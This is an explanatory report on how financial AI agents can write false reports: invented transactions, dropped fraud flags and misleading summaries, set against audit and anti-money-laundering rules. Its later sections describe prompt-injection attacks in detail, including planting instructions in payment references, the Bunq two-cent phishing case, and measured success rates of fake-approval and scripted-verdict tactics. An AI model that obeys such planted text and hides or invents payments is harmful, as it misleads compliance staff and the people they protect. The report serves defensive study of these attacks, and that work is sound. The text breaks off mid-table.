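# False data in reports written by financial AI agents: invented transactions, missing flags and how to check for them

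## What do financial AI agents report, and what makes a report false?

A financial agent is a language model that fetches financial records through software tools and summarises, classifies or acts on them. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Banks, accountants and compliance teams use these agents to read transactions and to write account summaries, reviews of fraud alerts, reconciliations and drafts of official filings. Here, "report" means any of these outputs, including those that go straight to another program.

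The bank or firm keeps its transactions in a ledger, the authoritative store of records, outside the model. A report can therefore be wrong while the ledger is right. Sometimes the model misreads a figure or reports a payment that nobody made. An outsider who controls a small part of what the agent reads, such as the reference line of a payment or the text of an invoice, can also word it so that the model leaves out a suspicious payment or lists one that never happened.

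### What the agents do at present

Investigating financial crime is one of the main uses of these agents. When a bank's monitoring system raises an alert, an investigator has to collect the customer's records from several systems before deciding whether anything is wrong. FIS (2026), whose software keeps the transaction records of thousands of financial institutions, announced an agent in May that collects this evidence, compares the activity with known patterns of laundering and brings the highest-risk cases to an investigator. FIS also expects the agent to improve the narratives in suspicious activity reports, which banks file to tell the authorities about possible crime. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were developing the agent with FIS at the time. It is unclear how much time the agent saves, because FIS promises to cut investigations "from hours to minutes" in one place and from days to minutes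 in another. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, makes the smaller claim that its agents halve the time staff need to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes ten agent templates built on its Claude models, including some for accounting teams. One reconciles general ledger accounts, another works through the month-end close and prepares journal entries, a third reviews financial statements before an audit, and a fourth assembles the identity files that banks must keep on their customers. Anthropic says users approve the work before anyone files it or acts on it, though the templates can also run by themselves on a nightly schedule. Goldman Sachs plans to use Claude for trade accounting and for taking on new clients, according to American Banker's *Goldman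 equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*.

Survey estimates of how many financial firms use AI agents vary. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, but more than half of those were still running pilots. (It also found that 57% of firms use AI for fraud detection, but that figure covers all kinds of AI.) The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, gives a higher figure. According to a Chinese news article on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of respondents have deployed agents and 2% give them much autonomy. Only about 100 British firms completed the full questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

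That 2% is less reassuring for reports than it looks, because an agent can write a false report without having any power to move money. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on agents that handle money, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only advises and people take every action. At the second, it executes pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits. At the third, it acts broadly under periodic review, and at the fourth, it runs a whole portfolio with no human approving individual transactions. The review concentrates on the top two levels, where an agent can move money without anyone's consent. But even agents at the advisory level write reports that people use to make decisions.

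Some of the agents that read bank records belong to customers rather than banks. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that large American banks have found customers' personal agents operating in online accounts, often because the customer shared a password. The banks have not vetted these agents and cannot control how they treat the text of a transaction.

### From the ledger to the reader

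Suppose a compliance analyst asks an agent to summarise the outgoing payments from one account and point out any that need review. The ledger lists eight payments, totalling €30,000.

| Record | Amount (€) | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1,200 | |
| T2 | 800 | |
| T3 | 9,400 | yes |
| T4 | 3,500 | |
| T5 | 2,400 | |
| T6 | 9,700 | yes |
| T7 | 600 | |
| T8 | 2,400 | |

A flag is a mark that a rule, a model or a person puts on a transaction that needs review. T3 and T6 are flagged because both went to the same payee and each is just under a €10,000 threshold. They total €19,100, and a pair like this can mean that someone split a larger sum to keep each payment below the threshold. T5 and T8 are separate payments that happen to be for the same amount.

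*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow such a request. The agent maintains a context, which is all the text the model receives each time the agent calls it. At first the context holds only the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is software the agent can run, in this case a query to the ledger. The agent adds the analyst's request and sends the whole context to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a tool call. Here the model would call for the account's payments, and the surrounding software would run the query and append the eight records to the context as text. The agent then calls the model again. This loop may repeat several times, perhaps to fetch the customer's file and some invoices, before the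 model writes its summary and the agent passes it to the analyst.

In this loop, the model receives a copy of the records and never handles the ledger itself. It generates new text, and nothing in the basic design ensures that the amount it writes for T6 matches the ledger, or that it mentions T6 at all.

Ordinary software keeps code separate from data, so a customer's name cannot normally become a command. In an agent's context, the developer's instructions, the analyst's request and the records form one run of text with no enforced boundary between them. Choi and colleagues regard this as the root of the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, similarly reports that current models do not reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted text, and that reading database records is part of an agent's normal work. On this account, a better-worded system prompt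 does not remove the problem, because the instructions and the outside text still share one context.

An indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material that the agent will read, so the attacker does not need to type anything to the agent. In the version that Choi and colleagues study, the tools all work as intended, and the attacker cannot alter the agent, its system prompt or the user's request. The attacker can only write text where a tool will later find it. This was enough for Vissers and Van hamme (2026), who used a €0.02 transfer to get a phishing message into the digital bank Bunq's own assistant, as described in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*.

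Planted text can mislead the model in two ways. In an instruction injection, the model treats the text as an instruction. For example, a payment reference might contain an order to omit T6. In an agent data injection, the model treats the text as trusted data. For example, an attacker might format a payment reference to look like a ninth ledger record. The agent then still does the task the analyst gave it, but uses the attacker's data.

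The summary then goes to a person, who may close the alert based on it, or to a program. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that model outputs in finance often trigger automatic steps, such as blocking a transaction or approving credit, with little opportunity for a person to intervene.

### Who writes each part of a record

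How much an attacker can do depends on which parts of a record can contain text written by outsiders. The fields of T6 have several authors.

| Field | Who writes the value |
|---|---|
| Record number | the bank's system |
| Time | the bank's system |
| Amount | the bank's system, from the sum it moved |
| Flag | the bank's monitoring rule, or a member of staff |
| Payee's name | the payer, or the payee when it registers as a merchant |
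| Reference | the payer, often copying what the payee asked for |

A payer chooses how much to send, and an attacker can choose to send two cents, but neither can make the ledger record €970 when the bank moved €9,700. The bank stores the reference exactly as the payer typed it, whether or not it is true.

Choi and colleagues divide an email record in the same way. The mail service supplies the field names, the message's identifier and the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and the body. Trusted and untrusted values are therefore a few characters apart in the same record, which is common in the data that agents' tools return. A payment record also mixes the two. Its reference is an untrusted field, meaning one whose text an outsider can write. "Trusted" describes who supplied a value, and the model may not distinguish trusted values from untrusted ones.

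Banks handle many such fields. Besides payment references, Vissers and Van hamme of the security company Blue41 list merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents, emails and staff notes on customers. Most of these were designed without considering that a machine might read the text and obey it. Invoices are riskier than payment records because the supplier writes nearly everything on them. The amount on an invoice is what the supplier claims the customer owes, while the amount in the ledger is what the bank paid.

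Agents read untrusted fields because they contain useful information. For example, the reference is often the only field in a payment record that gives the purpose, and an agent can hardly explain what €9,700 was for without it.

### Who might plant the text

An outside payer has the easiest access, because anyone who knows an account number can usually send it a small transfer with a reference of their choosing. The reference appears among the incoming payments, so it could affect the summary of the eight outgoing payments only if the agent's query also returned incoming ones or an earlier step had already brought the reference into the context.

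A supplier can influence more of the text an agent reads. It writes the invoice, picks its trading name and tells the customer which reference to quote, so its words can appear in the customer's own outgoing payments. It may want an agent to record an unpaid delivery as real, or to approve an inflated bill.

For a compliance team, the most awkward source of planted text is the account holder under review. This person writes the references on all eight payments and has the clearest motive to hide T6. The agent reads the eight records together, so the planted text could also be in the reference on T7, a €600 payment that no rule would flag. The account holder doesn't need to break into any system, because every customer fills in a reference on the bank's payment form.

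An insider, such as an employee, may be able to write in case notes, customer files or the ledger itself, including fields that no outsider can reach, and may know exactly how the agent presents its records to the model. If an insider alters the ledger, a report can agree with it and still misstate what happened. The definitions below take the ledger as correct, so they do not cover that case.

### Four kinds of falsehood

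Let $S$ be the set of ledger records the report should cover, here the eight payments. Let $F = \{T3, T6\}$ be the flagged records in $S$, and let $R$ be the set of transactions in the report. An item in $R$ counts as the same transaction as a record in $S$ when their record numbers match. Matching by amount would wrongly treat T5 and T8 as one payment.

A fabricated transaction is an item in the report that is not in the ledger (a member of $R \setminus S$).

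A suppressed flag can take two forms. The flagged transaction may be missing from the report, and so in $F \setminus R$. Or it may be in both $F$ and $R$ but have a false status, such as "cleared" when nobody has cleared it. The second form is easy to overlook because a reader who looks for T6 will find it in the report.

When a report alters the amount of a transaction $x$, the transaction is in both $S$ and $R$, but its amount in the ledger, $a_S(x)$, differs from its amount in the report, $a_R(x)$. Changing T6 from €9,700 to €970 would leave all the sets unchanged but remove the reason for the flag.

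A summary can leave out an unflagged payment, such as T7, without being false, because a summary is supposed to be shorter than its source. It becomes false if the agent presents it as complete.

These definitions apply regardless of what caused the false data. An invented payment is a fabricated transaction, and it misleads the analyst who reads about it, whether an attacker planted it or the model made it up on its own.

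The fourth kind is misleading prose, which sets do not capture. A report could list all eight payments with the right amounts and both flags, then add that T3 and T6 are routine instalments that should cause no concern, only because the reference on T6 contains those words. Every entry would be accurate, but the analyst would still be misled. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this mechanism judgment manipulation. An agent has to read data to make decisions, and the data can sway a decision even if the model never mistakes it for a command. In the paper's example, an agent reviews a research paper too favourably because it contains a sentence praising itself as the best work in its field.

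That work proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on content relevant to its task, and should not change when someone adds irrelevant persuasion. This standard is clear enough for a paper that contains praise of itself, but much harder to apply to payments. The word "instalment" in a payment reference is relevant because an investigator wants to know what the money was for, but it is also what someone splitting a large sum would write.

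The false report on the eight payments combines the first two kinds. It leaves out T6 and contains instead a rent payment of €9,700 that nobody made. Call the invented payment $X$. Then

$$R = \{T1, T2, T3, T4, T5, T7, T8, X\}, \qquad R \setminus S = \{X\}, \qquad F \setminus R = \{T6\}.$$

The analyst still sees eight payments totalling €30,000, including T3 with its correct amount. But the report shows only a single payment of €9,400 to the payee who received €19,100 according to the ledger. The second payment to that payee was the reason for flagging the first.

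## Why does a false report matter for fraud detection and compliance?

The false report on the eight payments shows the right number of payments and the right total, so a reader could easily accept it. Auditors dealt with this kind of error long before language models existed. They check separately for recorded transactions that never happened and for real transactions missing from the record. The rules on suspicious payments and company accounts depend on both checks.

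### Occurrence and completeness

Managers who present financial statements implicitly make claims, which auditors call assertions, about every item in them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, sorts these assertions into five categories in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions took place in the period, and completeness means that the statements include every transaction they should. Two others, valuation and presentation, cover the remaining kinds of false report.

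| What is wrong with the report | Assertion it breaks | Where a check has to start |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated transaction | Occurrence | The report |
| Flagged transaction missing | Completeness | The ledger's flags |
| Wrong amount | Valuation or allocation | Either one, comparing amounts |
| Flag shown as cleared | Presentation and disclosure | The ledger's flags, comparing status |
| Misleading prose | Presentation and disclosure | Neither, because someone has to judge it |

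In the notation used earlier, occurrence requires $R \subseteq S$. For a review of flagged payments, completeness requires $F \subseteq R$. These conditions do not exactly match those used in auditing, because we assume the ledger is correct, which an auditor cannot do.

A report can meet either condition and fail the other, so each needs its own check. An analyst who looks up every payment in the report will find that the ledger has no record of the invented rent payment, but will not find T6, because the report does not list it. To find T6, the analyst has to look in the report for each flag in the ledger. The PCAOB makes the general point that the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether a procedure tests for overstatement or understatement, and clicking through an agent's citations tests only for overstatement.

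### Reports of suspicious activity

American banks file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Treasury. The current rule is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the government's online text of federal regulations. It applies to transactions that total at least $5,000 when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or someone is trying to disguise where it came from.
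- Someone designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

Planted text can do the most damage under the last of these, because the payment reference is one of the available facts and a suspect can write an explanation there, such as "instalment". If the agent accepts that explanation, the bank has a reason not to file a report.

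Leaving out a payment can also remove the reason for suspicion. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their cash to stay below that figure. According to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four other agencies, amounts near the threshold do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank also needs some reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the rule. That guidance concerns cash, but the same reasoning would apply to T3 once T6 is missing from the report.

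A bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after it first detects facts that may justify one, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If laundering is ongoing, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The rule does not specify whether a bank has "detected" such facts if its monitoring system flags a payment and an agent then drops the flag. The bank must keep the SAR and the supporting documents for five years after filing.

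Regulation 2024/1624 imposes a similar duty in the European Union and applies to most firms from 10 July 2027. Until then, national laws based on an older directive apply. Under the regulation, firms must report suspicions promptly, whatever the amount involved, to the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives and analyses these reports. They must also answer the unit's requests for information, including transaction records, within five working days, which the unit can shorten to less than 24 hours in urgent cases. A bank that uses an agent to assemble those records has little time to check whether any are missing.

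The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is standardising the format of suspicion reports and transaction records. It consulted on draft templates between July and September 2026, as described in Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026). Firms that want to automate their reporting internally, without using the financial intelligence units' own platforms, would have to adopt the templates. A fixed format should make it easier for ordinary code to compare a report with the ledger, but it could also make it easier to send a false report that nobody has read.

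### Company books and audit evidence

Section 13(b)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep books that accurately and fairly reflect their transactions in reasonable detail. They must also maintain internal accounting controls, which include comparing recorded assets with existing assets at reasonable intervals. An agent that prepares journal entries poses a greater danger than one that only writes summaries, because it can enter a fabricated transaction in the books. A false sentence in a summary does not by itself put a company in breach. Criminal liability under these provisions requires knowledge, but the duty to keep accurate books applies even if no one intended to falsify them.

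An agent's reconciliation is "information produced by the company" under AS 1105, so an auditor who relies on it must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that. Staff assurances that the agent works well are not enough, because under the standard an auditor cannot conclude that a control is effective just by asking company personnel.

A newer paragraph, .10A, covers information that a company receives electronically from outside and passes to its auditor, such as a supplier's invoice or a bank statement. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over those steps. This requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so for companies that use the calendar year, it first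 applies to the 2026 audit.

The new test is aimed at changes to outside information, such as when an agent copies an invoice into a spreadsheet and changes the amount. It does much less against a supplier who plants text in an invoice before sending it, because the company can hand over the file unaltered and it will pass the test. The auditor still has to consider whether the source is reliable, although the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents.

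In the first staff example in PCAOB's *Evaluating the Reliability of External Information*, an auditor is testing the occurrence and allocation of operating expenses, and there is no more than a remote possibility that anyone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. That assumption seems harder to defend when a language model has rewritten the information before it reaches the auditor.

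### Who answers for an agent's error

The US rule requires "every bank" to file suspicious activity reports, and it makes no exception when software drafts the narrative. FinCEN or its delegates examine banks for compliance. The rule mentions an "agent" of a bank, but in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts on the bank's behalf. A contract might let the bank recover money from the software supplier, but it would not transfer the duty to file.

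In the EU, the firm also has the duty to report suspicions, and its compliance officer must send the report to the financial intelligence unit. Having a named person between the agent and the authorities helps if the agent has invented something, but not if it has left out a suspicion, because the officer then has nothing to send.

US and EU law treat false reports and missing reports very differently. US law protects a bank and its staff from liability to the people they report, and EU law protects disclosures made in good faith, even if no crime took place. Without such protection, banks would hesitate to report anyone. The protection doesn't cover a failure to report, and a bank that fails to file a required suspicious activity report (SAR) may have violated the Bank Secrecy Act. It is less clear whether a European firm acts in good faith when it reports an agent's invented payment without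 checking it, and the EU regulation doesn't specifically address that case.

### Which official guidance applies

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, its 2011 guidance on managing the risk of errors in models, on 17 April 2026. Papers on AI in banking still cite SR 11-7. SR 26-2 also replaced a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own versions of both documents the same day, along with its examiners' handbook on model risk management, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

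Citing the new document instead does not solve the problem, because SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a statistical model correctly flags T6, and a language model then omits the flag from its summary of the flagged payments. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the language model that made the error.

The Federal Reserve tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for tools that SR 26-2 doesn't cover. Several ideas in the guidance would apply easily to these tools, such as comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and having independent experts challenge the model. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act against a bank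 that breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

Other American proposals encourage banks to use more AI. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, partly to reduce the compliance burden. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, the rules would give banks credit for innovative work with demonstrable results, including effective use of AI. The Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that, under this proposal, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and pay less attention to isolated or immaterial ones. One suppressed flag looks isolated, even if the same wording in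 a payment reference would suppress flags on every account the agent reviews. The bank would have to find more than one case to know that the failure is systemic.

The EU's AI Act mostly does not treat the agents discussed here as high-risk, although financial AI is often described that way. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. An agent that summarises payments or reviews laundering alerts fits neither entry, though one whose reports feed into a decision on a personal loan might. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

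None of this guidance deals directly with planted text. The Federal Reserve lists the quality of inputs among the factors that affect a model's risk, but only for models that SR 26-2 covers. The OCC does not mention manipulated inputs in its bulletin. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation with no supervisory powers, makes a more specific request: it wants companies to test financial products built on language models against known threats, including prompt injection.

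### Why a missing flag is harder to notice

If an agent invents a suspicious payment, an investigator opens the case, looks for the payment in the ledger and doesn't find it. The bank wastes some hours but learns that its agent makes things up. When an agent leaves out a real suspicious payment, nobody opens a case, because nothing in the report gives the analyst a reason to look. The flag may still be in the monitoring system, and another bank may report the same payee.

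A bank can misjudge its agent's errors when some kinds are easier to notice than others. In a hypothetical month, an agent fabricates ten payments and suppresses ten flags, and staff notice nine of the fabrications but only one of the suppressed flags. The bank's error log would then show nine fabrications for every suppressed flag, although the two are equally common. A developer working from that log might reasonably instruct the agent to leave out anything it was unsure about, which would probably lead it to suppress more flags.

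FinCEN confirmed in 2025 that US banks need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). If they choose to, a short statement is enough in most cases. An agent's false summary can therefore lead an analyst to close an alert, and the bank may keep no explanation of why.

The EU regulation is stricter here. Firms must keep the transaction records and a record of each assessment, including the information they considered, even if they don't report a suspicion. If the firm files the agent's summary as its assessment, an inspector could compare it with the original transactions and find T6. But someone would first have to choose that case to inspect, and a closed alert with a tidy summary is not an obvious choice.

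The EU's requirements for human involvement have a similar gap. The regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" when AI contributes to certain decisions, such as refusing a customer, ending the relationship or changing how closely the firm checks them. Closing an alert is not one of those decisions. The safeguard mainly helps people whom the system wrongly suspects, which is a sensible aim, but it does not cover suspicious activity that the system wrongly dismisses.

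Fabricated payments can also do serious harm to innocent customers. An EU firm that suspects a transaction must normally hold it back until it has filed a report, and can then go ahead unless it is told not to within three working days. Neither American nor European banks may tell customers about a suspicion report, so a customer may not know why their money is late and can't point out that they never made the payment in the report. The EU regulation gives customers the right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions and the right to challenge them, but it exempts suspicion reports.

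Not every fabricated payment triggers an investigation. The invented rent payment, for example, looks ordinary. Errors tend to come to light when they create work for somebody, as invented suspicious payments usually do. Suppressed flags and invented innocent payments usually create no work, so they are more likely to go unnoticed.

### How one false report spreads

If the analyst accepts the summary and closes the alert, the customer's file will contain a note that someone reviewed the account and found nothing wrong. The next analyst or agent will read that note as background.

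The closed alert may also affect the monitoring system. Zeng and colleagues describe how financial AI systems reuse their outputs as later inputs, so that a small deviation can persist and grow. A bank that trains its monitoring model on past decisions would count this alert as a false alarm. The attacker could thus make that model less likely to flag the next pair of payments just under the threshold, including on other customers' accounts, without sending it any text.

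Six months later, a different payment might lead the bank to file a SAR on the same customer. If an agent drafts the narrative from the customer's file, it may leave out T6 again and describe the invented payment as rent. The supporting documents, which US rules treat as filed with the SAR, would contain T6 and no rent payment. An investigator could find the contradiction only by requesting them. After the bank files, FinCEN does not require a separate review of whether the customer's activity has continued. The bank can rely on its ordinary monitoring, which by then may include the retrained model.

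The error can also reach other firms. The EU regulation lets groups of firms share information about higher-risk customers, including their own risk analyses. They may share AI-generated information only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight, and a firm that receives it must make its own assessment. These rules should stop some invented payments from spreading. A recipient is much less likely to notice a payment left out by the bank that sent the information, because the payment may appear only in that bank's ledger.

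The alert review, the customer's file and the SAR may all agree by the time an internal auditor samples the case, but they aren't independent evidence because they all come from one summary. Under AS 1105, external auditors cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by obtaining more of the same type, and they must resolve any conflict between sources. Here, the conflict appears only when someone checks the ledger.

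## How can planted text make an agent leave out a flagged item?

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They hid instructions in the code of web pages, where a visitor would not see them, and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed the instructions when a user asked about the page.

In one of their tests, which resembles a suppressed flag, the researchers planted text instructing Bing Chat not to give any answers from the New York Times. When they asked for a summary of American headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When they asked about the newspaper itself, Bing Chat replied that the New York Times had lost its credibility. In one session it cited an article that was actually about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge. Greshake and colleagues did not measure a success rate,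 though they say the first version of a prompt often worked.

### From a payment reference to a missing payment

Suppose the account holder under review wants to hide T6, the flagged payment of €9,700.

1. The account holder makes T7, an ordinary payment of €600, and types into its reference a request to leave T6 out of any summary.
2. Some weeks later, the analyst asks for a summary of the outgoing payments, and the agent's query brings all eight records into the context, including the reference on T7.
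3. The model writes its summary a few characters at a time, and everything in the context can affect what it writes next. This includes both the analyst's request and the one in the reference.
4. If the model follows the reference, it describes seven payments. No software reports an error, because the query worked and the summary looks normal.

Developers try to prevent this by using special tags to mark the system prompt, the user's request and tool output in the context, and by training models to use tool output as information without obeying it. An attacker who can only fill in a payment reference does not control these tags.

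Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the style of a text can matter more than its tag. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag a text was under. The training texts were the same for every tag, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they tested it on a correctly tagged conversation about gardening, it gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability barely changed when they removed the tags (83%) or wrongly tagged the whole conversation as the user's words (85%).

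The same kind of measurement predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a secret file to an attacker, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted text was hardest to confuse with a trusted role to 70% when it was easiest to confuse with one. A payment reference worded like an analyst's request could therefore be more dangerous than one that looks like an attack, even though both have the same tag.

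Tags and warnings in the system prompt are still useful, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they do not create a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space, unless something enforces a separation between them. A bank cannot use the proof to estimate how often attacks will succeed, and the proof does not rule out controls outside the model.

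### The Bunq case

The best-documented attack on a bank's assistant through a payment became public in April 2026. Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers questions about the customer's account. Vissers and Van hamme tested it by sending a transfer of €0.02 with a carefully written description. The recipient then asked the assistant an ordinary question about recent transactions.

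The assistant fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and passed them to the model. The model followed the planted description, and the assistant showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The attacker had not touched the customer's phone or installed any malware. The message was more believable than a phishing email because it appeared in the bank's app and could mention real transactions.

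Bunq's guardrails, which are filters meant to catch attacks, missed this one because the description contained none of the stock phrases that filters look for and resembled ordinary transaction data. It became dangerous only when the assistant put it into the model's context and generated an answer. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences against prompt injection, independently supports this explanation with an example in which a guard model passes a planted bill because it looks like a normal one.

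Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with Bunq:

- giving the assistant fewer untrusted fields
- separating data from instructions more clearly
- restricting links in its answers
- monitoring its behaviour for anomalies

They say they confirmed with the bank that its changes fixed the vulnerability, but they don't say which of these remedies it adopted. The choice matters for suppressed flags, because restricting links would help against phishing but not against a summary that leaves out T6.

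The attack was a controlled demonstration that added false content to an answer but did not remove a flag. The account comes from Blue41, the security firm involved, which sells monitoring for AI agents. Blue41 has since published a version that does not name the bank. In it, the firm lists suppressed information among the signs that an assistant has been compromised, but gives no example.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an attack by the same route on a different bank's assistant. European payment references hold only 140 characters and exclude some symbols, but the researchers split their text across two one-cent transfers and had the assistant combine it into code that ran in the customer's banking session. The bank fixed the flaw in July, two days after the researchers reported it. The demonstration with transfers is weaker evidence than the Bunq case, because the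 researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own question to avoid sending too many suspicious payments through a live bank.

### Four ways to hide a payment

Text planted to keep T6 out of the report could tell the model to exclude it, claim that someone has already reviewed it, describe it as routine, or supply a finished answer for the model to repeat. The closest measurements of such attacks come from computer security, where analysts use language models to read logs of network activity. Like payment records, these logs can contain planted text, because an intruder writes some of the fields, such as the username in a login attempt.

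Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, generated artificial logs of intrusions and planted text in one field of each. They then gave the logs one at a time to GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, which labelled each log in one task and wrote a summary in another. Each figure below is based on 120 malicious logs, with no defence beyond a basic system prompt.

| What the planted text does | Intrusions labelled harmless | Summaries that omit, soften or dismiss the intrusion |
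|---|---|---|
| Orders the model to disregard its instructions | 0% | 7% |
| Claims authority and says the entry is approved | 68% | 49% |
| Imitates the end of the log and adds a verdict | 17% | 96% |
| Disguises an order as encoded text | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a control. The model missed none of the intrusions there, so it could evidently recognise them, and most of the failures in the other rows must come from the planted text.

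Direct orders to disregard all instructions had almost no effect here, probably because developers have trained models to resist that well-known wording. But asking a model to leave out one item is a much subtler attack. The New York Times test used this narrower kind of request, and it worked on a model from 2023.

False approval was the best way to get an intrusion labelled harmless. This tactic also suits compliance work, because an agent reviewing T6 should consider a colleague's genuine note that the payment has been cleared. The genuine note would be in the case file, while the false one is in a field that the customer filled in. *FinVault* (2026), a safety benchmark for financial agents, has a similar example in which a false claim of a system test leads an agent to split up a large remittance.

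Scammers have already tried planting false claims of approval. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The scammers hid text on the page, aimed at AI systems that review advertisements, claiming that a compliance team had already validated the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this fooled an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

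Planted text can manipulate a model's judgment by describing a suspicious item as routine, without giving the model an instruction to obey. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its network containing thousands of lines of notes that assured AI reviewers the code was safe. In *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare researchers added similar notes to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive. With 20 notes per script, the share that one cheaper model detected fell from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 or more, some models treated the repetition as a warning sign and detected more scripts.

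Across seven models, average detection fell from 67% without notes to 53% when the notes made up less than 1% of the file, but rose to 99% when they exceeded a quarter of it. This suggests that a brief reassurance, about the length of a payment reference, works better than a long one. However, file length probably explains some of the fall. Notes make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly long, and Cloudflare found that models detected just 12–18% of malicious scripts over three megabytes, with or without notes. An account with thousands of payments might likewise hide T6 without any planted text.

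A scripted answer was by far the most effective attack on summaries in the log test. The planted text imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict, as if the analysis were already complete. This is close to forging a record, because the text is made to look like part of the data or another analyst's conclusion. Limiting the model to a choice of prepared sentences reduced the attack's success rate from 96% to 38%, but the false verdict could still influence which sentence the model chose.

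Planted text probably has more ways to influence a summary because the model has to decide what to mention and how serious to make it sound. In the 96% condition, the summaries left the intrusion out, played it down or described it as needing no action. None counted as explicitly labelling it harmless, so a bank that searched its agent's summaries for flags falsely marked "cleared" would miss most attacks of this kind.

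These percentages should not be applied directly to banks. Pandey and Bhujang tested one model on artificial data, and they counted an attack as successful even when the summary mentioned the intrusion but played it down. The planted text was also always in the same log as the intrusion it was meant to hide. But an account holder who uses the reference on T7 to hide T6 needs text in one record to change how the model reports another.

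### Hiding the attack from the user

In a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes, text planted in one item made an agent leave out another. The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

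In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. An attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox and uses it to instruct the agent to mark another email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack that Dziemian and colleagues show, the agent does both and gives the user a harmless-looking summary of the other emails.

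This is the closest parallel to the attack on T6. The marketing email corresponds to the reference on T7, and the deadline email to the flagged payment. The unread mark is also a kind of flag, since it shows the user that an item still needs attention. Unlike the email agent, which could change the mark, a financial agent that can only read records could omit T6 from its summary but could not remove the flag from the monitoring system.

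Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed at least sometimes:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
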